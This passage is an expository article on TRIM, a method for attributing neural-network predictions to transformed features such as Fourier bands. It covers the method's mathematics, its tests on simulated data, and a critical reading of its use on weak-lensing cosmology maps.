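# TRIM (Transformation Importance), a method from Bin Yu's group for explaining neural networks through transformed features

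## Feature attribution and the choice of feature space

TRIM (Transformation Importance) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a trained neural network. Most methods of this kind score the raw inputs, such as the pixels of an image, but TRIM scores features computed from them, such as the frequencies that make up the image. Chandan Singh, Wooseok Ha, François Lanusse, Vanessa Boehm, Jia Liu and Bin Yu published it in March 2020 and revised their paper in June 2021. Singh's Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Useful interpretability for real-world machine learning* (2022), lists it as a 2020 workshop paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

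Yu is a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley. Her group develops ways to find out what a trained model has learned, often with scientists who need the answer for their own work. For TRIM, the group worked with cosmologists on a network that estimates the density of matter in the universe from simulated maps.

### Scoring the features of one prediction

A network f takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a prediction f(x). Feature attribution gives each of the d inputs a score for its contribution to that prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys additive methods, whose scores usually add up to the difference between f(x) and the prediction for a baseline. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image or the average of the data. A positive score means that the feature pushed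 the prediction up. The scores describe only the model, so a high score for a feature is not evidence that changing it in the world would change the outcome.

TRIM is also a post-hoc method, which means it explains a trained network without changing it. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, contrast post-hoc methods with model-based interpretation, where the analyst builds a model simple enough to read directly, for example one with only a few non-zero coefficients. Simple models often predict poorly from complex data such as images, so post-hoc interpretation may be the only option there.

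### Frequencies in place of pixels

A transformation T describes the input x in a new form, s = T(x). The standard example is the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves, each a pattern of stripes with its own spacing and direction. Low frequencies contain broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies contain fine detail. The inverse, T⁻¹, adds the waves to recover the original image exactly.

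The transform of a two-pixel image consists of two numbers, the mean of the pixels and half their difference. The image (3, 1) has mean 2 and half-difference 1, and adding and subtracting these gives back the pixels, 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. Larger images need more waves, but the transform and its inverse are still linear, meaning that each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. Vielhaben and colleagues (2023) point this out for signals in time in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*.

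The network still takes pixels as input, so TRIM puts the inverse transformation in front of it to convert frequencies back into pixels. It then applies an existing attribution method to the combination. The group mostly used contextual decomposition, a method it had developed itself.

An image has as many frequencies as pixels, so the transform alone does not shorten the explanation, but grouping the frequencies into bands does. Each band is a range of frequencies, which corresponds to a range of sizes of structure in the image. Scores for a dozen bands can replace tens of thousands of individual scores.

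### The case against pixels, and its limits

The group's argument starts with the person reading the explanation, since scientists rarely have a theory about the brightness of a single pixel. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) illustrates the problem with a network small enough to understand by hand. The network sorts signals by their main frequency, using one layer with two filters, a step that sets negative values to zero, and an average. Scores for individual time points are high at regular intervals, which leaves it unclear what the network responds to. When the same attribution method is expressed in frequencies, it assigns all the credit for signals of one class to a single component at 1 Hz, which is consistent with what the filters do.

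That example favours frequencies because the two classes differ in frequency. Pixels are better for explaining a network that checks one spot in an image. A single bright pixel contains every frequency in equal strength, so an explanation that needs only one pixel would involve the whole spectrum. A radiologist also can't use a frequency band's score to find where on the scan to look. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) notes a related limit in FLEXtime, a later method that selects frequency bands in time series. FLEXtime assumes that a signal's character stays constant, so it finds which bands matter but not when. Some raw inputs, such as a person's age or income, are already meaningful without a transformation.

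Correlation between features also makes attribution difficult. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are always equal in the data. Networks that use only the left pixel, only the right pixel or the average of the two then make identical predictions on every image, so the predictions alone don't determine how to divide credit between the pixels. Attribution methods divide it by convention. Many estimate how the prediction would change if a feature were missing, and replace the feature either with typical values, regardless of its neighbours, or with values that fit the neighbours. Sarpong and Commey note that the two conventions agree only when the features are independent. Using typical values produces images unlike those in the training data, because the replaced pixel clashes with its surroundings, while using values that fit the neighbours can give credit to a pixel that the network ignores.

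The dispute would disappear if the features were independent, and the Fourier transform partly achieves this. Different frequencies are uncorrelated when the statistics of the images are the same everywhere, as in a texture, but not in portraits where the face is always in the centre. Even uncorrelated frequencies can depend on each other. For example, a sharp edge forms only when waves of many frequencies have crests that line up at the same place.

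Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, also argue that setting a frequency's power to zero really removes the wave, whereas no pixel value means "missing", since black is a colour like any other. This seems right as a definition of absence, but an image that lacks a whole frequency band is unusual, and a network that has only seen complete images may respond to it erratically.

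Finally, bands are often easier than pixels to compare between inputs. The pixel at a given position may show an eye in one photograph and sky in the next, so its average score over a thousand photographs is not very informative. A band refers to the same range of sizes in each image, provided that the images share a scale. The same cell would fall in different bands in two microscope images taken at different magnifications. Pixels are also comparable when the images are aligned, like handwritten digits centred in their frames.

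In *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) claim only that transformed features "can be" more independent, more meaningful and more comparable. Whether they are depends on the data and the transformation T, so the group leaves the choice of T to someone who knows the field.

### Forerunners: LIME and SHAP

Methods that explain a model in units other than its own inputs predate TRIM. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (this is Sameer Singh, not Chandan). LIME describes an input by a list of ones and zeros. Each entry indicates whether a word is present in a text, or whether a patch of similar neighbouring pixels in an image keeps its content or turns grey. LIME switches entries off at random, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them, giving more weight to samples close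 to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They call such lists "simplified inputs" and write x = hₓ(x′) for the mapping that turns a list x′ back into a real input. They proved that only one set of additive scores meets three conditions: the scores sum to the prediction, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The theorem holds for a given mapping hₓ, and a different mapping has a different unique set of scores, though people often cite the theorem as a reason to regard SHAP's scores as the correct ones.

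TRIM generalises this idea by replacing hₓ with T⁻¹. In SHAP and LIME, the mapping is specific to one input, since a list of ones can only be interpreted alongside the image whose patches it switches on. TRIM uses the same transformation for every input, and s records the amount of each feature rather than whether it is on or off. An invertible T also keeps all the information in x, while a list of patches may be unable to express what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro", which the presence or absence of patches cannot explain. Features that separate colour from brightness could explain this model's behaviour.

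### Scores depend on the whole coordinate system

The freedom to choose T has a drawback that even a linear model can show. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) gives the standard rule for linear models: a feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the baseline. A simple example is the model f(x) = x₁, which outputs the first pixel, applied to the two-pixel image x = (3, 1) with a black baseline (0, 0).

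| Coordinates | Values | The model in these coordinates | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 3 and 1 | x₁ | 3 and 0 |
| mean m and half-difference h | 2 and 1 | m + h | 2 and 1 |
| x₂ and difference d = x₁ − x₂ | 1 and 2 | x₂ + d | 1 and 2 |

Every row adds up to the prediction, 3, but the contrast between the pixels contributes 1 in the second row and 2 in the third. This difference doesn't come from the factor of two between h and d, because if the second row used d, the model would be m + d/2 and the contrast would still contribute 1. Changing a feature's units should not change its score. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls this property affine scale invariance and illustrates it with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

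The effect of the difference x₁ − x₂ on the prediction depends on which other feature is held fixed. Raising the difference by one unit with the mean held fixed raises x₁ by a half and lowers x₂ by a half, so the prediction rises by a half. With x₂ held fixed, x₁ rises by the whole unit and the prediction rises by one. In the Physics Forums post *Why it's just as important to specify what you're holding constant*, pervect (2011) traces the point to Roger Penrose, who called it the second fundamental confusion of calculus. Calculus Subwiki's *Meaning of partial derivative depends on entire coordinate system* gives an example from economics, in which a country's military spending depends on its population and its GDP per head. The effect of GDP per head when population is fixed differs from its effect when total GDP is fixed, and may even have the opposite sign, because with total GDP fixed,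 population has to shrink as GDP per head grows.

The second pixel's score, like the contrast's, varies between rows. It is 0 in the first row and 1 in the third, though the model never reads that pixel. Many attribution methods guarantee a score of zero to any feature the model does not use, but whether the model uses a feature depends on the choice of coordinates.

The importance of a frequency band therefore depends on which other features describe the input. In the Fourier transform (the second row of the table), these are all the other frequencies. Another transformation could contain a feature that looks the same as the band but give it a different score. Both scores would be correct, since each measures importance relative to a different set of other features.

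The contributions also depend on the baseline. Measuring from a grey image (1, 1) instead of a black one changes those in the second row to 1 and 1. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found the same weakness in a popular rule that multiplies each input by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input. Shifting all inputs by a constant changed the maps this rule produced.

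Such effects also occur in real data. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept a trained income classifier fixed and replaced a person's exact age with one of twelve equal age ranges. Age fell from first to fifth in SHAP's ranking for that person, and in other cases it moved by as many as 20 places. Grouping ages discards information, so it is more than a change of coordinates, but it raises the same practical concern that a company wanting to hide its use of age can look for a representation that does so. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they sort methods by five choices, including the baseline. The features to be scored are chosen before any of these, and a report of TRIM scores needs to list them all.

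### Three criteria for an explanation

Murdoch and colleagues propose three criteria for judging an interpretation. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Even a perfect explanation of a poor model reveals little about the world. Descriptive accuracy is how faithfully the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into their problem. They write that in genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model, but these interpretations should be consistent.

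Predictive accuracy is set during training, so a post-hoc method can improve only descriptive accuracy and relevancy. Changing the feature space can improve relevancy. For example, it gives cosmologists scores for sizes of structure, which they already reason about.

Descriptive accuracy is a separate matter. Every row of the table describes the model exactly because the model is linear. For a deep network, the attribution method has to approximate, and its errors carry over to any feature space. Singh's thesis cites evidence that many popular methods produce similar maps for a trained network and for one with random weights. Applying such a method to frequencies instead of pixels would not make its output depend any more on what the network learned. Even a good method can mislead if the model multiplies the strengths of two frequency bands, because separate scores hide the fact that the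 bands matter only jointly.

Relevancy may also be mistaken for accuracy. Experts find scores in a familiar feature space easy to read, and easy to believe when they match expectations. Singh warns that researchers often rely on a few hand-picked explanations that look reasonable but that nobody could prove wrong. Simulation is a firmer check. A researcher can plant a known feature in artificial data, train a network until it predicts almost perfectly, and count how often the scores identify that feature.

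## How TRIM computes a score

A TRIM score requires a trained network f, an input x, a transformation T, a mask M that selects some of the transformed features, and an existing attribution method, attr. Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, combine them as follows:

TRIM(s) = attr(f′; s), where f′ = f ∘ T⁻¹ and s = M ⊙ T(x)

The symbol ∘ chains two functions, so f′ applies T⁻¹ first and then f. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

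### From pixels to transformed features

A network with two input pixels and a single unit can illustrate the definition. Let f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output is positive when the first pixel is brighter than the second by more than 0.5. For the image x = (3, 1), the output is 1.5.

Written as its mean m and half-difference h, this image is T(x) = (2, 1). The pixels differ by 2h, so f′(m, h) = ReLU(2h − 0.5), which again equals 1.5 at (2, 1). The two functions agree on every input because f′(T(x)) = f(T⁻¹(T(x))) = f(x) whenever T⁻¹ undoes T exactly.

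The mask selects what to score. For the half-difference, M = (0, 1), and M ⊙ T(x) = (0, 1). In pixels, this part of the image is x′ = (1, −1). For a frequency band, M is one inside the band and zero outside it, and x′ is a filtered image that contains only structures of the chosen sizes. If several bands cover all frequencies without overlapping, their filtered images add up to the original.

TRIM scores x′ as part of the full input x, which the group writes as attr(f; x′, x). The formula, read literally, gives the attribution method only the masked features, as if the network's input were just the filtered image. Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, use a clearer notation, in which the attribution method works on all the transformed features and the selection only determines which scores to read off.

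### Transformations that lose information

Some useful transformations have no exact inverse. T⁻¹(T(x)) is then only an approximation of x, and f′ would explain the network's prediction for the approximation. TRIM therefore computes the residual, r = x − T⁻¹(T(x)), and adds it back inside the network:

f′(s) = f(T⁻¹(s) + r)

When s = T(x), the two terms add up to x, so the network makes the same prediction as it does for the original input. The residual stays fixed while the attribution method varies s.

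Suppose T keeps only the mean of the two pixels. T maps the image (3, 1) to 2, T⁻¹ maps 2 to the uniform image (2, 2), and the residual is (1, −1). Without the residual, the example network would output ReLU(−0.5) = 0 instead of 1.5.

Gradients can be wrong in the same way. A unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − 2.5) is active for the real image, so raising the mean raises its output, but it is inactive for the uniform image, where its gradient is zero. Singh and colleagues add in their 2021 review that the approximation may be unlike the network's training data.

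Adding the residual back corrects the prediction but doesn't explain the residual's effect. In the example, f′(m) = ReLU(2 − 0.5) = 1.5 for every value of m, so the mean should get a score of zero and the residual accounts for the whole prediction. Someone who looked only at the scores of the transformed features would miss this. Contextual decomposition (CD) can score the residual like any other part of the input, and reporting that score would make sense whenever T is not invertible.

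### Contextual decomposition

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced CD for LSTMs, a type of network that reads a text word by word. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended it to other networks, including the convolutional networks common in image analysis.

CD sends the input through the network and splits each layer's activations into β, which comes from the selected features, and γ, which comes from everything else. The two always sum to the layer's activations. TRIM starts with β = x′ and γ = x − x′, so any residual goes into γ. The score is the value of β at the output. Computing it takes about as much work as an ordinary prediction.

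A linear layer multiplies its input by weights W and adds a constant, the bias b. CD multiplies β and γ by the weights separately and shares out the bias in proportion to the absolute size of the two results:

new β = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

new γ = Wγ + b · |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

At a ReLU, CD applies the function to β alone and assigns the rest of the output to γ:

new β = ReLU(β)

new γ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

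In the example network, W computes x₁ − x₂ and the bias is −0.5. If pixel 1 is the selected feature, then Wβ = 3 and Wγ = −1. Pixel 1 therefore receives three quarters of the bias, −0.375, and its score is 3 − 0.375 = 2.625. The same calculation gives the other scores:

| Selected feature | Wβ | Wγ | Share of the bias | β before the ReLU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 3 | −1 | −0.375 | 2.625 | 2.625 |
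| Pixel 2 | −1 | 3 | −0.125 | −1.125 | 0 |
| Mean | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-difference | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The scores for the mean and half-difference describe this network well because it ignores overall brightness and responds only to contrast. The two scores add up to the network's output of 1.5.

The pixel scores add up to 2.625, which is more than the output. Pixel 2 scores zero, even though the output would rise to 2.5 if that pixel were black. Its contribution before the ReLU is negative, and the ReLU rule turns negative contributions into zero. CD scores therefore need not add up to the prediction. The group treats the discrepancy as information about interactions. Both pixels together score 1.5, and subtracting their separate scores gives an interaction of −1.125.

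An older rule avoids the discrepancy in this example by averaging the effect of adding β to nothing and the effect of adding β to γ. With the bias shared as before, pixel 1 would score 2.0625 and pixel 2 −0.5625, which add up to 1.5. Singh, Murdoch and Yu abandoned this rule because it gave very large scores to irrelevant areas in deep image networks. They based the decision on how the heat maps looked, and found little difference between the two rules in smaller networks.

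A simpler alternative to CD is to run the network on the selected part alone, which Singh and colleagues call "build-up". For pixel 1 this gives f(3, 0) = 2.5, less than CD's 2.625, because the whole negative bias now counts toward pixel 1's score. In a network made only of linear layers and ReLUs, with no biases, the two methods would always give the same score, since CD would process β exactly as the network processes x′.

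CD and build-up also differ at max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring activations. CD keeps the same ones that the network picks for the full image, whereas build-up picks them using the filtered image. Singh, Murdoch and Yu found that in VGG-16, a large network for classifying photographs, the two methods were similar in early layers but diverged in later ones.

### Inputs unlike the training data

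This similarity to build-up matters because the selected part of an input may not resemble anything in the training data. The half-difference of the example image is (1, −1), which has a negative brightness, and a photograph with its lowest frequencies removed also has negative values. Build-up, LIME and SHAP all run the network on such artificial inputs.

One common objection is that the output may change because the input looks strange rather than because it lacks information. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, don't find this convincing for a single trained model, since replacing the features did change its prediction. They argue that the problem is how people interpret the score. People expect it to reflect what the network learned from data, but the network did not learn from the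 data how to respond to unfamiliar inputs, so its response depends heavily on other things, such as its random starting weights.

In one example, a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. The explanation method removes a word by replacing it with a mask symbol that never appeared in this training. Every score then depends on the model's prediction for that symbol, which the training data did not determine.

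García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues measured how artificial inputs affect three sound classifiers (*Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, 2026). They used spectrograms of 1,100 clips. A spectrogram shows how the frequencies in a sound change over time. The researchers replaced patches of the spectrograms with zeros, the average strength of each frequency, or noise, and none of these fillers was neutral. When zeros replaced a whole clip, two classifiers ranked "silence" first and the third ranked "music" first. With noise, the classifiers most often predicted "white noise" or "static".

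The researchers also partially masked clips and compared the outputs with a straight line from the fully masked clip's output to the original's. Between 41% and 77% of the change was perpendicular to this line. Methods that track only one class's score cannot detect most of this perpendicular change.

CD reduces this risk but does not remove it. The sum β + γ matches the real input's activations at every layer, but β still passes through each ReLU on its own, much as a filtered image would. Plain gradients avoid the problem because they are computed at the real input, but they describe only the effect of very small changes.

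Training a network on masked inputs can make them familiar to it. Hase, Xie and Bansal trained text classifiers on additional copies of the texts with most of the words removed, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. This produces a different network, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one, but scientists who train their own networks could include filtered images from the start.

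*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) proposes a stricter solution, defining attribution so that only unmodified data may contribute to an explanation. This definition would rule out many established methods and seems too strict for TRIM's purposes. Filtered images can be realistic, since a blurry telescope also removes high frequencies, and a scientist may want to know how the network would respond to such images.

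### A test with a known answer

Singh and colleagues tested TRIM on artificial data for which they knew the important frequency. They drew each input value independently from a standard normal distribution, picked a frequency at random, and labelled each input according to whether its value at that frequency was above the median. After training a three-layer network to predict the label, they checked whether TRIM gave this frequency the highest score.

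They repeated the test on 500 datasets with four attribution methods: CD, SHAP, DeepLift, and Integrated Gradients. DeepLift traces the difference from a baseline back through the layers, and Integrated Gradients combines the gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

| Method inside TRIM | Error | Datasets with the wrong top frequency |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.4% | 2 |
| DeepLift | 3.6% | 18 |
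| SHAP | 4.0% | 20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.2% | 21 |

CD's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, while the other three methods are practically tied. CD's low error also suggests that nearly all the networks had learned to use the right frequency. If the other methods explained the same networks, most of their errors came from the methods rather than the networks.

Still, this is an easy case. The input values are independent and have equal variance, so the frequencies are independent too, and a method can't mistakenly assign the important frequency's score to a correlated neighbour. Only one frequency matters, so there are no interactions to account for, and the network is small. Artificial inputs do little harm here because zero is an ordinary value for a frequency in these data. The test also checks only which frequency scores highest, so a method could pass it and still get the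 relative sizes of the scores wrong, which would matter for comparing frequency bands.

The group is also cautious about such tests. In their 2021 review, Singh and colleagues write that simulation can serve as "a weaker form of reality check", but only when it captures reality well.

Because the Fourier transform is exactly invertible, the test measures the attribution method, not the change of features. TRIM can be only as faithful as the method inside it, so the group also relies on earlier evaluations of CD, which gave mixed results. Murdoch, Liu and Yu compared CD's word scores with the coefficients of a linear model. The correlation was 0.76 on film reviews, against 0.72 for Integrated Gradients, and 0.52 on Yelp reviews, where the other methods ranged from 0.34 to 0.56.

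In another experiment, Singh, Murdoch and Yu asked eleven graduate students to use explanations to pick the more accurate of two networks. For networks that classify photographs, students who saw CD scores alone did no better than chance. They did better with an extension, which TRIM doesn't use, that arranges the scores in a hierarchy. These evaluations were about words and pixels, so they are only indirect evidence about frequencies.

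The choice of attribution method can change the result considerably. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Running TRIM with two methods would show whether a ranking of frequency bands depends on the choice. Even if the two rankings agreed, both could be wrong, which is one reason to add tests that randomise the network's weights.

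### Topics, sounds and digits

A transformation that cannot be inverted exactly adds a difficulty that did not arise in the Fourier test. Singh, Ha and colleagues trained a three-layer network to recognise fake news, with 94.8% test accuracy. The network receives a bag of words, which records the words in an article but not their order. For the explanation, T converts the words into ten topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. A topic model had learned these groups from the articles.

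The group averaged the CD scores over the 4,160 test articles that the network correctly identified as fake. The topic with the highest average has "clinton", "hillary", "fbi" and "emails" among its ten main words, according to the lists in Singh's thesis.

Ten topic values cannot determine all the words in an article, so converting them back yields a typical vocabulary for that mixture of topics. The residual contains everything that sets the article apart from that vocabulary. A fake-news detector could easily depend on such details, such as the name of a website or one author's favourite phrase. The group did not report a score for the residual, so it is unclear how much of the predictions the topics explain. The experiment also had no known answer to compare with, though it is plausible that articles about Clinton's emails would stand out in a collection from around the 2016 US election.

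Two smaller examples apply TRIM to other data, though neither tests whether the scores are right. In the first, a network classifies city sounds directly from their waveforms, and TRIM uses Integrated Gradients to score the frequencies. The transformation is exact, but the network identifies only 57.2% of the sounds correctly, so even faithful scores would describe a mediocre model. In the second, a network recognises handwritten digits with 97.7% accuracy. T uses non-negative matrix factorisation to represent each image as a sum of parts, and CD shows which digit each part supports most.

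The group also proposes learning T instead of choosing it in advance. An algorithm would adjust T, while keeping it invertible, until most of the transformed features and most of their TRIM scores are close to zero. Ha and colleagues later applied this idea to wavelets, which are short, localised waves. Since scores depend on the coordinate system, such a search can make an explanation shorter without making it more accurate. Ha and colleagues note that in their simulation, many other coordinate systems would predict the outcome equally well, and the only advantage of the true wavelets is that they give the most concise description.

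## What the cosmology experiment found

TRIM's main application uses the Fourier transform on a problem where nobody knows in advance which frequencies are important. The network estimates Ω_m, matter's share of the universe's energy density, from simulated maps of matter on the sky.

### Weak lensing and the power spectrum

Gravity bends light. On its way to Earth, light from a distant galaxy passes through unevenly spread matter, which slightly stretches and magnifies the galaxy's image. This effect is called weak gravitational lensing. It is too small to detect in one galaxy, because galaxies have different shapes to begin with, but astronomers can measure it by averaging over many. From these measurements they compute a convergence map. Liu, Bird and colleagues (2017), in *MassiveNuS*, define the convergence κ in a given direction as

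κ = ∫ W(z) δ(z) dz

Here z is redshift, which increases with distance, and δ measures how far the density of matter at that distance exceeds the cosmic average. The weight W is largest roughly halfway to the galaxies whose light is bent. Convergence is positive in directions that cross galaxy clusters and negative in directions that mostly cross voids, the emptier regions between them. Ω_m affects the map both as a factor in W and by changing how matter clumps.

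Cosmologists usually summarise such a map by its power spectrum, the average squared strength of the waves at each frequency. They express frequency as a multipole ℓ, which corresponds to structures about 180°/ℓ across. For example, ℓ = 180 corresponds to about one degree, and ℓ = 10,800 to about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree.

The power spectrum would describe the map completely if the waves were independent, but gravity pulls matter into compact clusters, where the crests of many waves line up. Neural networks can use these alignments, which the power spectrum does not measure. The review *Machine-learning applications for weak-lensing cosmology* (2026) cites a network that improved on statistics like the power spectrum by a factor of about five on noiseless maps. Networks remain a standard tool for the task, and *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026) uses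 one as a baseline for estimating Ω_m.

These networks learn from simulations, because there is only one real universe and nobody knows its exact Ω_m. Simulations are less reliable at some scales than at others, so a network that depends on the less reliable scales could do well in tests but fail on real observations. Knowing what a network uses can also lead to better conventional methods. For example, Singh describes a statistic, based on the steepness of a map's peaks, that researchers devised after looking at the first layer of a lensing network.

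### The network and its frequency scores

Singh and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on maps from MassiveNuS, a public collection of 101 simulated universes. Jia Liu, who co-wrote the TRIM paper, led the team that made the collection. For each universe, the team simulated about a billion particles in a large cube as gravity pulled them together, then traced light rays through the result.

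The TRIM group chose ten universes, with Ω_m between 0.20 and 0.42, and used 10,000 maps from each. The source galaxies are at redshift 1, so their light has travelled for almost eight billion years. Each map covers a square 3.5 degrees wide, and the group reduced it to 256 × 256 pixels, each 0.8 arcminutes wide.

On 10,000 test maps, the network reached an R² of 0.92, meaning its predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in Ω_m. If the test maps were spread evenly over the ten universes, the typical error was about 0.017.

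The group then used CD to score frequency bands 2,700 wide in ℓ, and divided each score by the predicted Ω_m. The average score peaked near ℓ = 10,000 and fell at higher frequencies. Across universes with Ω_m of 0.20, 0.28, 0.33 and 0.38, the scores near the peak grew with Ω_m, making the other frequencies relatively unimportant.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the network concentrates on the most informative part of the power spectrum. They argue that chance differences between maps hide the effect of Ω_m at larger scales, and that the simulations lose power at smaller scales because of their limited resolution. They add that structures near the peak seem to be galaxy clusters, which are very sensitive to Ω_m. At low Ω_m, the network would then rely on other information that is not confined to one scale. They present the results as promising evidence that TRIM can help check whether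 a network has learned physics or simulation artifacts.

### The position of the peak

The published frequency axis extends higher than the pixel size allows. It has marks up to 25,000 in both the paper and Singh's thesis, where a footnote confirms that the unit is the multipole, ℓ. A wave needs at least two pixels, so 0.8-arcminute pixels cannot represent waves above ℓ = 13,500 along the rows and columns, or above about 19,000 along the diagonals.

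A factor-of-two error in the unit conversion would explain this, since one wave per pixel corresponds to ℓ = 27,000. The peak would then be near 5,000 instead of 10,000. Neither text settles which value is correct.

The position is also imprecise because neighbouring bands overlap. In the group's example images, the bands are centred 1,350 apart, half the width of a band, so the scores of neighbouring bands partly measure the same waves.

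The argument about large scales holds at either position. Only 18 different waves longer than a degree fit into a map 3.5 degrees wide, so their average strength varies a lot by chance. Many more waves fit at smaller scales. *Fisher Forecasts for Cosmological Yields from 3×2pt Analysis* (2026), a study for the Roman Space Telescope, finds that the four smallest-scale bins constrain cosmology about as well as the twelve largest-scale bins.

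The argument about small scales has a problem. Liu and colleagues report that their maps lack power at high ℓ because of limited resolution. The loss is worse for nearer source galaxies, and redshift 1 is the nearest in the collection. Thiele, Hill and Smith (2020), in *Accurate Analytic Model for the Weak Lensing Convergence One-Point Probability Distribution Function*, found that the loss starts near ℓ = 1,000. They could reproduce it by blurring the clumps of matter in a theoretical model. Applying their blur to matter halfway to redshift 1 gives a rough idea of its size:

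| Multipole ℓ | Size on the sky | Size at the halfway distance | Power left after the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.8 arcminutes | 5.2 megaparsecs | 97% |
| 5,000 | 2.2 arcminutes | 1.0 megaparsec | 55% |
| 10,000 | 1.1 arcminutes | 0.5 megaparsecs | 20% |

At ℓ = 10,000, the structures are smaller than the average distance between the simulated particles, which is 0.7 megaparsecs (about 2.3 million light years). The simulations can show finer detail in clusters, where particles crowd together. Still, the peak is well inside the range where the simulations lose power, even if its true position is ℓ = 5,000.

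This undermines the claim that the network avoids unreliable scales, but it doesn't show that the network relies on an artifact. In maps without noise, a network can use weakened waves as long as they still differ between universes. Simulations may also reproduce these differences more accurately than they reproduce the power itself. Liu and colleagues report that the relative effect of neutrino mass stays accurate down to scales slightly smaller than those at ℓ = 10,000.

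The scores could still reflect an artifact of the simulations. Every universe in the collection has the same number of particles in a cube of the same size, so the particles are heavier where Ω_m is higher. Their mass doubles between the lowest and highest Ω_m in the experiment. Heavier particles make the maps grainier, and a network could use this as a clue to Ω_m. The effect is probably small, but it would be strongest at high frequencies, where the scores peak.

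TRIM cannot separate this from real structure, because a frequency band contains both. A better test would be to simulate the same universe at a higher resolution and see whether the prediction and the scores change. Liu and colleagues ran two of their universes at a higher resolution to check the power spectrum of matter.

The link to galaxy clusters is plausible but loose. A large cluster is a few megaparsecs across, so ℓ = 10,000 corresponds to the size of its dense centre, not the whole cluster. The sharp peak at the centre contains waves of many frequencies, including those near ℓ = 10,000. But Thiele and colleagues found that the loss of resolution also reduces the number of pixels with very high convergence, so the simulations are least accurate in cluster centres.

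### What the scores say about the network

Some of the curve's shape could arise even if the network had no preference for any scale. A band of fixed width contains more waves at higher frequencies, about seven times as many at ℓ = 10,000 as at 1,350. Above about 12,000, the bands start to extend past the pixel limit, so they contain fewer waves. If every wave contributed equally, the scores would rise to a peak near 12,000 and then fall. Waves differ in strength, so this is not a prediction for the real network, but interpreting the group's curve requires a comparison of this kind. If the true peak is at 5,000, the number of waves cannot explain why the scores fall beyond it.

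CD also explains the whole predicted value, not its difference from the average. All ten universes have an Ω_m within 0.11 of 0.31, so a large part of each prediction is the same for every map. A band can score highly by contributing to this common part, which does not help to tell universes apart. The peak's growth with Ω_m is therefore better evidence than its height that the network uses these scales to distinguish universes.

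A high score also doesn't mean that the network uses the power spectrum. The filtered image for a band keeps the positions of the crests as well as the strength of the waves, so the network may respond to the shapes of structures within the band. If it recognises clusters by how large and small waves line up, separate band scores cannot show it. CD can also score interactions between bands, but the group did not report those scores for the lensing network.

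Using only ten universes creates another problem, because each value of Ω_m occurs with just one neutrino mass and one value of A_s, the strength of the initial ripples in the density of matter. Ω_m and A_s have a correlation of about −0.5 across the ten universes, so the network could use signs of a low A_s as evidence for a high Ω_m. It could also learn to recognise each universe and output a stored Ω_m for it.

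This limits what readers can infer from the R² about other universes, but it doesn't fully explain the trend in the scores. The universes with the lowest and highest Ω_m in the group's comparison have similar values of A_s, 2.31 and 2.20 billionths.

The maps within each universe aren't entirely separate either. Boyle, Uhlemann and colleagues (2021) note in *Nuw CDM cosmology from the weak lensing convergence PDF* that the maps come from a single simulated cube, which the software rotates and shifts at random. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that one cube can supply tens of thousands of statistically independent maps, but the test maps can still contain clusters that appeared from another angle in the training maps. Testing the network on a newly simulated cube would rule out the possibility that it had memorised those clusters.

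### Bright regions, voids and noise

*Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing* (Zorrilla Matilla, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) analyzed a similar network using pixels instead of frequencies. The network estimates Ω_m and σ₈, a measure of how strongly matter clumps today, from maps of 101 simulated universes with source galaxies at redshift 1. The researchers trained it once on noiseless maps and once on maps with shape noise, which arises because galaxies are not perfectly round even before lensing.

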